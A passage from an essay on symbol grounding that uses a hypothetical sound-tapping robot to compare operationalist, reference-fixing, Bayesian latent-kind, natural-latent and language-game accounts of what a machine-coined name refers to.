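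This view also makes repairs puzzling. Suppose an engineer replaces the tapping robot's pitch detector with the distance detector. A high note that fades at once used to be a K1 and now is not. The engineer will say that she has corrected a fault, but if the name refers to the procedure, she has only changed what the name refers to. Calling the new detector better because it is more useful does not avoid the problem. It is more useful because the left-hand bin now holds more of what the scrap dealer will buy, and the dealer buys metal, so being metal is still the standard for comparing detectors.

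The physicist Percy Bridgman accepted this kind of consequence. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he held that a concept is the same thing as the set of operations used to measure it, a view known as operationalism. Surveyors can measure a length by laying rods end to end or by sighting with light, and Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, these were two concepts and should have two names. He let physicists use one name for convenience as long as the two methods gave the same results wherever both worked. He was this strict because Einstein had shown that physicists went wrong by assuming that distant events could be simultaneous in a sense independent of any way of measuring it.

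Bridgman would give the robots two names, one for ringing and one for conducting, and would treat the robots' agreement about spoons as a discovery that the two properties occur together. This is consistent, and it is sensible when nobody has reason to think the two tests detect the same thing. It fits less well with what people do when instruments conflict. If two thermometers in one bath give different readings, a physicist usually asks which is faulty, and operationalism makes that question hard to understand if the thermometers work in different ways.

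If the procedure is instead the meaning of K1 but not what K1 refers to, the robots may be like people who say "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" without knowing that both are Venus. They could then disagree about the bowl, provided that both names refer to metal. But neither procedure accepts all metal things and nothing else, so a name that is true of whatever passes its robot's test does not refer to metal. If procedures fix reference in that way, the two names are true of different things and there is again no disagreement. A procedure might also fix reference by supplying samples, in which case the name refers to whatever hidden property explains the samples' readings. If the procedure is only evidence, the robots have conflicting evidence about a single question, which is how their engineers would treat the case. That claim does not settle what makes the question one about metal.

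Suppes saw that private procedures make communication difficult to explain. He proposed that speaker and listener need *result-congruent* procedures, which always give the same results in the current context. He compared them to two programs, one of 500 lines and one of 550, that run at different speeds but return the same output for every input in a given range. In a workshop that contains only steel and wood, the two robots meet this condition and could use K1 with each other without trouble. Their procedures would give different results for the glass bowl, and they would then have to paraphrase, as Suppes expected people to do.

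He also held that two procedures can test for one property, and that properties are "abstractions of procedures". He admitted that there was no precise theory of how to perform the abstraction, which matters in the case of the robots. If two procedures test for the same property only when their results always match, the robots are testing for two different properties, ringing and conducting. If both procedures count as tests for metal despite their different results, someone must already have the property of being metal in mind to group them together, so the property doesn't come from the procedures.

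### Fodor's objection and the replies

Jerry Fodor made the best-known attack on this approach in *Tom Swift and his procedural grandmother* (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, described its targets as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor's main complaint was that a procedure specifies what a machine does, while a theory of meaning should explain how the machine's symbols relate to the world. Procedural semanticists often compared understanding a sentence to compiling a program, which means translating it into instructions a machine can execute. According to Fodor, this translation only replaces some symbols with others, and the new symbols need a meaning too. The machine is then in the same position as Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary.

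The robot's detector illustrates the problem. It is a program that takes two numbers and returns a result. Given the length and width of a leaf in centimetres, say 2.1 and 1.0, it will go through the same steps as for a pan and return K1. Nothing in the program determines whether K1 is about pans or leaves.

Woods could reply with a point he made in 1975, before Fodor published. He wrote that the operations of real machines can characterise procedures, which are "thereby anchored to physics". In 2010 he claimed that his theory was the first to provide a principled causal relationship between meanings in the head and physical objects. His example was a robot that can identify snow, measure its colour spectrum and so check whether snow is white. On this view, K1's procedure includes the hammer and the microphone as well as the program. Feeding the program the measurements of a leaf would be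 a different procedure, so the leaf example doesn't count against his view.

This reply answers the charge that procedures are only programs. But Fodor also charged that a theory that adds sensory tests becomes a version of *verificationism*, the older doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. He thought that doctrine had failed, partly because philosophers had never managed to define ordinary words in terms of what people sense. A procedural semanticist can respond in part with Suppes's example of the cow, in which the procedure takes in new data as the observer approaches and can correct its early mistakes. This account allows for some errors, but not for one that survives the whole procedure, such as mistaking a replica for a cow when it would pass every test the observer would ever run.

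Woods's appeal to a causal connection also does not determine which cause K1 is about, because the bowl, its vibration, the sound in the air and the current in the microphone all help to cause the reading.

Johnson-Laird published a reply to Fodor in the same year, and Fodor answered with *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). The debate went on long enough for the computer scientist Yorick Wilks to call it chronic. A more radical response is to reject Fodor's demand altogether. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport argues that relations among symbols are enough for the kind of meaning a computational theory of understanding needs, and that an expression's meaning is its role in the whole system of expressions. This view may explain how the robot uses K1 in reasoning, such as when it infers that every K2 is a K1. But the robot's other symbols don't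 show whether K1 is true of the glass bowl.

Fodor's own theory gives procedures a smaller role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that, in his view, the concepts behind single words get their content from certain external relations to things in the environment. If K1 stands for metal because of such a relation, the hammer is just one means of maintaining that relation. An engineer could replace the hammer with electrical contacts, and K1 would still stand for metal as long as the relation still held.

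The philosopher Jody Azzouni holds that procedures connect our empirical terms to their referents, which both sides could largely accept. We can recognise sea water by tasting it, and physicists have more complicated methods for detecting the particles that their terms name. This does not make sea water the same thing as the taste test, and tap water with the right amount of salt would pass the test without being sea water. Yet a term would be of little use in describing the world if no procedure connected it to anything. The hammer gives K1 a connection of this kind, but it connects the name both to things that ring and, less reliably, to things made of metal.

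## The view that a name refers to a hidden property behind the cluster

Anyone who thinks K1 stands for metal has to explain how a name the robot coined from two measurements of a sound can refer to something the robot cannot sense. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave such an explanation for ordinary words in the 1970s. They argued that people can pick out and name a thing by how it looks, feels or sounds, and that the name then refers to the thing even if those qualities change.

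### Fixing a reference without giving a meaning

In lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke criticised the logician Gottlob Frege for using "sense" both for a name's meaning and for whatever determines what the name refers to. Frege supposed that a description such as "Plato's most famous student" could both give the meaning of "Aristotle" and determine whom it refers to. Kripke thought that a description often only determines what the name refers to. *Reference-fixing* means using a description or a sample to settle what a name stands for, without making it the name's meaning.

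"Plato taught Aristotle" could have been false, because Aristotle might never have gone to Athens. But "Plato taught Plato's most famous student" could hardly have been false if Plato had a most famous student. If "Aristotle" meant "Plato's most famous student", the two sentences would have the same meaning, and this difference would be hard to explain. The difficulty disappears if the description only settles which man the name stands for, since we can then use the name to talk about what that man might have done.

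Kripke treated words for substances in a similar way. People might introduce "gold" as the name of the substance that nearly all the items in a certain pile are made of. The items look yellow, and looking for yellow things is a good way to find more gold. But iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is also yellow and shiny, and it isn't gold. Kripke also imagined people discovering that gold was really blue and that an optical illusion had made it look yellow. They would conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. So the description can fit things that aren't gold and fail to fit gold itself.

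Chemists eventually found that gold has atomic number 79. Kripke held that this is a necessary truth, although people could learn it only from experience. Nothing with a different atomic number would be gold, even if it were yellow.

These conclusions depend heavily on what people would say about imaginary cases. *Comments on Naming and Necessity* criticizes this method and quotes Kripke's example of someone using an apparatus to fake lightning. Kripke expected his readers to agree that no lightning had occurred, but the example gives anyone who disagrees little reason to change their mind. The practice of testing gold is better evidence. Buyers pay assayers to examine metal that already looks like gold, which would be pointless if looking like gold were enough to make it gold.

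Putnam's best-known example, from *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), describes a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, even if two speakers had the same thoughts and sensations when they used the word.

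Something similar could happen to two robots with identical programs. Suppose every ringing object in one robot's workshop is metal and every ringing object in the other's is glass, but the robots record exactly the same numbers. Their clusters match, so if the cluster supplies the meaning, there is no reason to say that their names differ in meaning. On Putnam's view, the names may refer to different properties, because different properties explain the readings.

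Suppose the robot introduces the name K1 for whatever property of A, B and C explains why they ring. Introducing a new name for whatever property explains an observed pattern is a *baptism*. If the property that explains the ringing is being metal, then the lead weight is a K1 and the glass bowl is not. The robot with electrical contacts could use a different description to refer to the same property, and the two robots would then really disagree about the bowl.

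The robot would also know, without running another test, that A, B and C have the property if K1 refers to anything. Kripke made a similar point about the standard metre stick. Someone who uses the stick to fix the length of a metre knows without measuring that the stick is one metre long, although it could have been longer or shorter.

Names of this kind may still need some descriptive content. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) raises the worry that knowing what a word such as "gold" means must involve more than being able to use it for the right kind of thing. The philosopher Richard Gray argues that words for natural phenomena, such as "light", differ from words for substances in ways that count against treating them as free of descriptive meaning. Kripke proposed to fix the reference of "light" as whatever in the world affects our eyes in a certain way. K1 could be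 more like "light" than like "gold", since the robot coined it for things that affect its microphone in a certain way.

### Oved's model of baptism in the mind

Kripke's speakers already have concepts such as "substance" and "pile" when they introduce a word. The philosopher Iris Oved asked how a learner could acquire a new concept in a similar way. She was responding to Jerry Fodor. As *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) explains, Fodor argued that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate, even the concept of a carburetor.

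Oved (2009), in *Baptizing meanings for concepts*, pointed out that thinking about gold is not the same as thinking about something that is probably yellowish, probably shiny and probably malleable, so she did not try to build the concept out of those features. When she presented her theory at Rutgers University (2009), she suggested that a learner treats a cluster as a sign of an underlying kind rather than as the concept itself. Franklin would accept her account of how the learner finds the cluster, but they differ over what the learner then names.

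In *Concepts as Representations for Essences*, Oved, Cheung and Barner (2014) divide the process into four steps. First, the learner assumes that the many features it can observe depend on a smaller number of hidden properties. This assumption is general, and the learner makes it before it has any particular property in mind. A child who doesn't yet have the concept of an apple might still expect a fruit's look and taste to depend on what kind of fruit it is. One object may have several hidden properties, each of which explains different features.

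Second, the learner looks around and finds that objects cluster. Some of them are red, round and sweet, for example.

Third, it infers that the objects in a cluster share a hidden property that explains their similarity. It compares several possible explanations, which may differ in how many kinds they include and in how those kinds are related to colours and shapes. To choose among them, it uses Bayes' rule:

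P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

An explanation's probability after the learner sees the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of those data if the explanation is true.

Fourth, the learner assigns an arbitrary mental name to the property. For apples, the reference-fixing description would be roughly "the hidden property of these objects that explains why they are alike in redness, roundness and sweetness". The name is an *atomic concept*, meaning that it is not composed of other mental representations, so it does not contain this description.

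The learner still remembers that apples tend to be red, but as a belief it could give up. If it moves to a place where the apples are green, it can revise the belief and keep the concept. This also suggests an answer to the worry about what people know when they know the word "gold". They know a good deal about gold, and most of it could turn out to be false without changing what the word refers to. A blind child could learn the same concept of an apple from taste and touch, as long as the child's description picks out the same property.

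### Whether people look for hidden properties

Oved, Cheung and Barner tested the first step by asking people to describe imaginary creatures. They counted *generic* sentences, such as "Apples are round", which describe a kind and can be true despite a few exceptions. "All of the apples are round" is not generic because it describes particular apples. The researchers expected people to use more generic sentences when they thought a pattern reflected the nature of a kind.

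In the first experiment, 106 adults saw a planet with three kinds of creature, each kind in its own colour. Some of them had first read that a jar of creatures in assorted colours had exploded and scattered its contents at random. Generic sentences, such as "Kirbos are red", made up 26% of this group's responses and 51% of the other group's. However, the people who read about the jar had also seen each kind in several colours, which gave them another reason not to write such sentences.

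The second experiment, with 73 people, removed this difference by presenting the explanation only in text. One group read that a creature's blood permanently determines the colour of its fur. Another read that creatures bathe in coloured pools, so their fur can change colour from day to day. A third group, which read no explanation, used generic sentences significantly more often than the group that read about pools, and did not differ significantly from the group that read about blood (p = 0.078).

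Oved and colleagues concluded that people infer a hidden property by default. The results more clearly support the weaker conclusion that people distinguish lasting patterns from accidental ones. Someone who stored only associations and how stable each one was would also avoid writing "Kirbos are red" after reading that a kirbo may be green tomorrow. The lack of a significant difference between the group that read no explanation (23 people) and the group that read about blood (27 people) is also weak evidence that the two groups think alike, because the groups were small.

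### The network and a worked example

Oved and Fasel (2011), in *Philosophically Inspired Concept Acquisition for Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the model into a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with the probability of each variable's values given the values of the variables that point to it. Their network represented hidden kinds as values of a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that is inferred to explain the observations.

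In Oved, Cheung and Barner's version of the network, one arrow runs from an object's fruit-kind to its colour and another to its shape. A software "robot baby" used this network to learn how many kinds of fruit its world contained and how colour and shape depended on kind. This shows that a program can find kinds and name them without building the names out of colours and shapes. The result is weaker evidence about how a robot would get its first idea of a hidden kind, because the researchers had already put a variable for fruit-kind in the network.

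The hammer robot could use a network with the same form. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it records pitch only as high or low and decay only as long or short. It assumes that half of all objects have some hidden property. An object with the property has a 0.9 chance of a high pitch and a 0.8 chance of a long decay. Without the property, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. Pitch and decay are independent given the property, so once the robot knows whether an object has the property, its pitch gives no further information about its decay.

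The robot taps an object and observes a high pitch and a long decay. The probability that an object has the property and gives both readings is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.36. The probability that it lacks the property and gives both readings is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.01. Given these readings, the probability that the object has the property is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.01), or about 0.97.

| Reading | Chance of this reading | Probability of the property given the reading |
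|---|---|---|
| High pitch, long decay | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| High pitch, short decay | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Low pitch, long decay | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Low pitch, short decay | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The table also shows how a hidden property can explain why two features tend to occur together. Half of all objects have a high pitch and half have a long decay, so a quarter would have both if the features were unrelated. The network predicts 37%, because an object with the hidden property is likely to have both features and an object without it is likely to have neither.

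The figure of 0.97 concerns only whether this object has the hidden property, assuming that the property exists. To judge whether it exists, the robot has to compare a network that includes the property with one in which pitch and decay are unrelated. Its six original objects all had either a high pitch and a long decay or a low pitch and a short decay. Each of these combinations has a chance of 0.37 in the first network and 0.25 in the second, so the ratio for all six objects is (0.37/0.25)⁶, or about 10.5. If the robot started out undecided between the two networks, it should now be about 91% confident in the one with the hidden property. A real program would also have to learn the chances, which are given in this example.

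### Choosing what to test next

A robot that can act can look for evidence instead of waiting for it. In *Intrinsically motivated information foraging*, Fasel, Wilt and colleagues (2010) rewarded agents at each step for having less uncertain beliefs about the world. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The agents found ways of exploring that took account of the long-term effects of their actions, and they adapted to noisier sensors and limited memory.

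In the hammer example, the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that an object has the property, which is one bit of entropy. If it measures only the pitch, the probability moves to 0.9 or 0.1, leaving 0.47 bits. If it measures only the decay, the probability moves to 0.8 or 0.2, leaving 0.72 bits. A robot with time for one measurement should therefore choose pitch.

*InfoMax Control for Acoustic Exploration of Objects by a Mobile Robot* (Rebguns, Ford and Fasel, 2011) applies this approach to a physical robot that explores objects by sound. The approach gives the machine in Oved's model a way to seek out evidence as well as receive it. But reducing uncertainty doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a robot's network has room for only one hidden property, the robot can become very confident about which objects have it and never discover that it has treated two properties as one.

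### When the cluster splits

Suppose the workshop now contains eight objects with a high pitch and a long decay. Four are steel and four are glass, but the robot does not know this and calls them all K1. An engineer then gives it a magnet and a pair of electrical contacts. The steel objects stick to the magnet and conduct electricity, but the glass objects do neither.

The robot compares two explanations. In the first, all eight objects belong to one kind. Half the members of that kind stick to magnets and half conduct, and the two properties are independent, so each of the eight results has a chance of 0.25. In the second, there are two equally common kinds. Members of one have a 0.9 chance of each property, and members of the other have a 0.1 chance of each. An object then has a 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41 chance of having both properties, and the same chance of having neither.

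Each object therefore favours the second explanation by 0.41 to 0.25, or 1.64 to 1. Suppose the robot prefers simple explanations and initially considers one kind ten times as likely as two. After testing four objects, it is 42% confident that there are two kinds. This rises to 54% after the fifth object and 84% after the eighth.

The change affects the robot's predictions about a ninth object that rings when tapped and sticks to the magnet. Under the first explanation, the object still has a 0.5 chance of conducting electricity, but under the second, the chance is 0.82. The robot now has reason to coin two names, such as K4 for the kind that sticks and conducts, and K5 for the other.

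How readily the robot adds kinds depends on its prior. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) discuss when something is different enough from past experience to count as a new kind. They describe a model by the psychologist John Anderson that has no fixed limit on the number of kinds. In that model, the prior chance that the next object belongs to a new kind shrinks as the learner meets more objects. With a typical setting, it is 1 in 7 after six objects and 1 in 61 after sixty. Anderson also treated a spoken label as one more feature to predict, so if an engineer called some of the ringing objects "steel", the word would be evidence about their kind in the same way as the magnet.

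It is harder to say what K1 referred to before the split. If clusters ground names, there is little to explain, because the old cluster still exists and now contains two smaller ones. If K1 was supposed to refer to a hidden property, the answer depends on how the robot introduced it. When the robot first used the name, its sample consisted of A, B and C, which were all metal. K1 may then have referred to metal all along, and the robot was wrong about the glass. If the original sample had mixed steel and glass, the name might have referred to something they share, such as low internal friction, or to nothing. (Even an all-metal sample has several properties in common, so a further argument is needed to show which one the name picks out.)

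Kripke thought that people react to such discoveries in different ways. If the first samples of gold had turned out to contain two substances, people might have said that there are two kinds of gold, or dropped the word. Putnam gave the real example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that clusters may split or merge, and that it can then be hard to say what the original concept meant.

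### When there is nothing to name

The most serious objection to this view is that a latent variable in an agent's model may not correspond to any property in the world. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* describes an agent that filters and combines its observations to update a model of the world, using latent variables for higher-level concepts that it does not observe directly. Such a variable can help the agent model the world even if nothing outside the agent corresponds to it.

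In the worked example, the robot could store a table of the frequencies of the four combinations of pitch and decay (0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37) instead of assuming a hidden property. This table would predict future readings exactly as well as the network. The earlier ratio of 10.5 to 1 counted against the claim that pitch and decay are unrelated, but not against the claim that they are related with no hidden property behind them.

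More measurements can help. With four yes-or-no tests, a table that allows every possible pattern needs 15 independent numbers, while a network with one hidden property needs only nine, one for how common the property is and two for each test. So the network rules out many patterns that the table allows. If the readings keep fitting the network, the robot has better reason to think something real connects them, though it still doesn't know what that is.

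A pattern might also have a real cause that isn't a property the objects share. Suppose the left half of the workbench is a steel plate and the right half is foam. The engineer happens to put three wooden blocks on the plate and three on the foam. When the robot taps the blocks on the left, the plate rings, and the robot records the same numbers it once recorded for A, B and C. It introduces a name for the hidden property of those three blocks that explains the ringing. No such property exists, because the ringing comes from the plate. The robot could discover this by moving one of the blocks to the foam and tapping it again.

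Oved replies that the name expresses a hypothesis. In her dissertation, she wrote that the learner coins a mental term for a "(purported) property-kind", which leaves open whether such a kind exists. Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers looked where he told them to and found Neptune. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. "Vulcan" therefore refers to nothing, although it began, like "Neptune", as a label for whatever explained some measurements.

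This reply allows for mistakes that the other views have trouble describing. The robot can misclassify the glass bowl, and it can also be wrong that K1 names anything. A name that refers to nothing may still be useful for a while. The robot with the divided bench could put every block it calls K1 in the left-hand bin and correctly predict that the block will ring again if it stays where it is.

But the robot may be in the same internal state whether or not its name refers, so facts outside the robot must help determine whether it does. The robot's own contribution also needs explaining, because Oved's reference-fixing description includes the ideas of a property and of an explanation, and the hammer robot has no symbols for either. An engineer can say that the variable in its network stands for a hidden cause, but that sounds like the outside interpretation that symbol grounding was meant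 to avoid. The engineer also partly chooses the direction of the arrows, since a network with arrows running from pitch to the hidden variable and from there to decay can fit the same readings.

A defender of the view can point to how the robot uses the variable. Suppose an engineer wraps a pan in felt so it no longer rings. A robot that treats the hidden property as the cause of the ringing will predict that the pan still sticks to the magnet and will ring again when the felt comes off. Meanwhile, it will keep calling the pan K1. Its table of frequencies gives it no reason to do any of this, because the table records only which readings have occurred together.

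## The view that a name refers to what different agents can share

A fourth view is that a name refers to whatever its users could have in common despite differences in their internal models, senses and histories. People, for example, use the word "spoon" for the same things without comparing what goes on in their brains. If a robot has a variable only because of an accident in how it learned, and no other robot would have anything like it, that variable is a poor candidate for what K1 refers to.

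The view has a statistical version and a social version. The goal of the statistical version is to find parts of one agent's model that must have a counterpart in any other good model of the same data. The social version is about how agents come to share names by talking about the things in front of them, even though they cannot inspect each other's models.

### Same predictions, different hidden properties

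In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when people and AI systems, or people from different cultures, can translate each other's concepts. They start from a problem Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different internal structures.

To illustrate this with the hammer robot's network, suppose two robots, Alice and Bob (named after the agents in the paper), each use one hidden property to explain whether an object's pitch is high or low and its decay long or short. In Alice's model, as before, an object with the property has a 0.9 chance of a high pitch and a 0.8 chance of a long decay. Bob's model swaps the numbers for pitch and decay.

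Both models predict the same frequencies for all four combinations of readings, so no amount of tapping could favour one model over the other. But when an object gives a high pitch and a short decay, Alice puts the probability that it has the property at 0.69 and Bob at 0.31. If each robot uses K1 for its own hidden property, they will tend to disagree about the quarter or so of objects that give mixed readings, though neither has made a mistake.

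Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain of avoiding this. More exactly, they ask when Alice's latent variable must be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of Alice's. Alice does not know which variable Bob uses. The theorem assumes only that:

- both robots make the same predictions about the data
- both divide the data into the same two parts, here pitch and decay
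- each robot's latent variable fully explains the connection between those parts.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ be the pitch, X₂ the decay time and Λ a latent variable. A *natural latent* is a latent variable that meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Pitch and decay time are independent given Λ, as in the hammer robot's network.
- *Redundancy*: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either the pitch or the decay time is enough on its own to work out Λ.

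Suppose that in a tidier workshop every metal object rings above 1.8 kHz for more than 0.8 seconds, and every other object rings below 0.8 kHz for less than 0.4 seconds. Within each group, pitch and decay time vary independently. Whether an object is metal meets both conditions, so it captures everything the two readings have in common and nothing else. The exact pitch meets the mediation condition, since someone who already knows the pitch learns nothing more about it from the decay time. But it fails the redundancy condition because nobody can work out the exact pitch from the decay time. A variable with the same value for every object trivially meets the redundancy condition, but it fails the mediation condition because it doesn't explain why high notes last longer.

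This guarantees translation because each value of Bob's variable must determine whether an object is metal. Suppose one value did not. Some objects with that value would have a metal pitch and others a non-metal pitch, and likewise for decay time. Bob's variable meets the mediation condition, so pitch and decay time are independent among these objects, and Bob would expect some of them to have a metal pitch and a non-metal decay time. But Alice's model rules out such objects, and Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so no such value can exist.

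Bob's variable may contain more information than Alice's. For example, it might also record whether a metal object is steel or brass. Bob can then translate Alice's K1 as "steel or brass", but Alice has no translation for "brass". If Bob's variable also meets the redundancy condition, the translation works in both directions, and the two variables differ only in their labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Bob might use a very simple model whose latent variable is just the pitch. To guarantee a translation even then, Alice needs a variable that anyone could work out from the pitch alone. Bob might instead use the decay time, so Alice's variable must fully meet the redundancy condition. This argument assumes that her variable meets the mediation condition. Without that assumption, as a reader noted in an online discussion of *Natural Latents*,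 Alice could use a constant, which anyone can translate but which has no content.

Real readings are noisy, so the theorem also has an approximate form. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in Λ after an agent sees only one part of the data. If Bob's variable meets the mediation condition exactly, the entropy of Alice's variable given Bob's is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. If pitch and decay time each indicate metal correctly 99% of the time, each error is about 0.08 bits, so at most 0.16 bits of the original one bit remain. In the example where Alice and Bob disagreed, the errors were 0.47 and 0.72 bits. Their sum, 1.19 bits, exceeds the one bit of entropy that a yes-or-no variable can have, so the theorem gives no useful bound in that case.

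### A model of word meaning built on clusters

In an earlier essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell used natural latents to explain how children can learn a word from one or two examples. One could ask so many yes-or-no questions about a million-bit image that a child who treated each one as a possible meaning of "cup" would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the child must have narrowed the possible meanings to a small set before hearing the word.

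That conclusion is a little too strong. The set of possible meanings could be huge as long as children and adults expect the same few to be likely, much as someone who hears "the moon" thinks of ours without having ruled out the moons of Jupiter. But on both accounts, most of the learning happens before the learner hears the word, as Franklin also thought.

In the model, an agent first runs a clustering algorithm on its data. It then hears a word applied to an object, checks which cluster the object belongs to, and attaches the word to that cluster. If the clusters overlap little, about one example per cluster is enough. An engineer could tap a pan, say "metal", and expect a robot to use the word correctly for the next pan.

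Unlike Franklin, Wentworth and Lorell require the cluster label to be a natural latent, so that another agent who makes the same predictions will have an equivalent label. The meaning of a word is a value of this variable, such as "cluster = 2", and they call such content "interoperable" because it matches content in other minds. The model therefore describes what speakers have in their heads when they understand each other. It would need a further step to explain how their words refer to the pans themselves.

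They tested the idea on a classic dataset of measurements from about 150 iris flowers. The algorithm described the data as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, and they ran it twice from different starting points, with each run representing one agent. The model uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that an agent can still work out the label after losing any one of the four measurements. With two measurements, this is the same as the stricter condition, since losing one leaves only the other.

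| Uncertainty about the cluster label (bits) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Added by losing sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Added by losing sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Added by losing petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Added by losing petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |
| Left when all four measurements are known | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Upper limit, given the other run's label | 0.366 | 0.444 |
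| Actual value, given the other run's label | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Total, with no information | 1.570 | 1.571 |

The upper limit for each run is the sum of its four losses plus the uncertainty that remains in both labels once all the measurements are known. The actual figure was well below this limit. Knowing a flower's label in one run removed about 86% of the uncertainty about its label in the other.

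This was an easy test, because both runs used the same algorithm, flowers and measurements. The mediation error was zero only because the algorithm assumes that measurements are independent within a cluster, which may not be true of real flowers. The upper limit also leaves out differences between the two runs' predictions, which Wentworth and Lorell did not know how to include. They acknowledged that cluster labels are far too simple to represent most everyday words, and they sketched a second model in which nouns stand for clusters of shapes and verbs for clusters of movements.

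The model also assumes that both agents start with equivalent features, though the units can differ. If Bob recorded pitch as the nearest piano key and Alice recorded it in very narrow bands that matched the keys, their natural latents would be the same. But the conductivity robot has no record of pitch, so it and the tapping robot have no common data to predict. Wentworth and Lorell are willing to assume that agents at least agree on which things are near each other in space and time, and they hope to build shared features from that agreement. The social version of the view starts from agents whose readings differ.

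### Discrimination games and naming games

The social version comes from experiments with *language games*. Wittgenstein introduced the term. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) explains that he thought words acquire meaning only when people use them to do things. The AI researcher Luc Steels turned the idea into games that robots and simulated agents could play.

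A *discrimination game* needs only one agent and no words:

1. The agent observes several objects, one of which is the topic.
2. It assigns each object to one of its categories.
3. It succeeds if no other object falls into the same category as the topic.
4. If it fails, it adjusts a category or creates a new one so that it can tell these objects apart.

Suppose the hammer robot has only K1 and a category for everything else, and the objects are a pan that rings at 2.0 kHz, a bell that rings at 2.6 kHz and a wooden block. If the topic is the bell, the robot fails to distinguish it from the pan, because both are K1s. It might then divide K1 at 2.3 kHz. The data don't need a natural boundary there, so a discrimination game can produce categories even where values vary smoothly. This helps with words like "warm", which were a problem for Franklin's claim that grounding must be clustering.

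A *naming game* needs two agents:

1. The speaker and the hearer observe the same objects, and the speaker picks a topic without revealing it.
2. The speaker says its preferred word for the topic, or invents one.
3. The hearer points to the object that it thinks the word stands for.
4. The speaker shows whether this is correct. If it is, both agents strengthen their use of the word and weaken its competitors. If it isn't, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer learns the word for it.

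When many agents play this game in random pairs, they can settle on common words without anyone in charge.

Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme combined the two games in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005). Their simulated agents had to distinguish and name colour samples. The speaker played a discrimination game to find a category for the topic, then said the word it linked to that category. Success or failure in communication changed the agents' categories as well as their words.

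Steels and Belpaeme compared this with agents that learned colours alone. These agents developed categories that worked well for telling samples apart, but the categories differed from agent to agent. When the agents also talked, their categories became more alike. Simulated evolution could also produce shared categories without conversation, by spreading the same inherited categories through a population. Steels and Belpaeme took no final position on how people acquire colour categories, but they argued that any account of shared categories has to include the demands of communication.

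Their result suggests that the data alone do not fix what a name stands for. The solitary agents had the same kind of colour vision and saw the same range of samples, but they drew different boundaries. This does not conflict with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Colours shade into one another, so an agent that sees only part of the evidence often cannot tell which side of a boundary a sample lies on, and the theorem's redundancy condition fails.

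### The Metropolis-Hastings naming game

The listener in Steels's games finds out whether it was right. The psychologist Michael Tomasello objected that children learn few of their words this way. They do, however, often attend to the same thing as the adult who is talking. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, therefore replaced feedback with joint attention. Their game works as follows:

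1. Both agents observe the same object, and each forms an internal representation of it from its own sensors.
2. The speaker proposes a name at random, favouring names that are more probable given its own representation.
3. The listener accepts or rejects the name.
4. After going through all the objects, the listener updates its categories to fit the names it now uses, and the agents swap roles.

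The listener accepts the name with probability

r = min(1, P(z | proposed name) / P(z | current name))

where z is the listener's own representation of the object. If the proposed name fits z at least as well as the current one, the listener always accepts it. If it fits half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. The listener never needs to see the speaker's reading.

The two robots that disagreed about the glass bowl could play this game. Suppose they use two names, K1 and K2, that were equally common at first. The bowl rings, so the tapping robot's reading is eight times as likely for a K1 as for a K2. The bowl does not conduct, so the conductivity robot's reading is 20 times as likely for a K2 as for a K1. When the tapping robot proposes K1 and the conductivity robot currently calls the bowl K2, the conductivity robot accepts with probability 1/20. When the conductivity robot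 proposes K2 and the tapping robot currently calls the bowl K1, the tapping robot accepts with probability 1/8. If they keep playing and their categories stay the same, they will call the bowl K1 in 8/(8 + 20), or 29%, of rounds.

An observer who could see both readings and applied Bayes' rule would also give K1 a probability of 29%. Taniguchi and colleagues proved that this agreement holds in general. Their game is a form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. Together, the agents sample from the distribution that a single mind would calculate from both sets of sensors.

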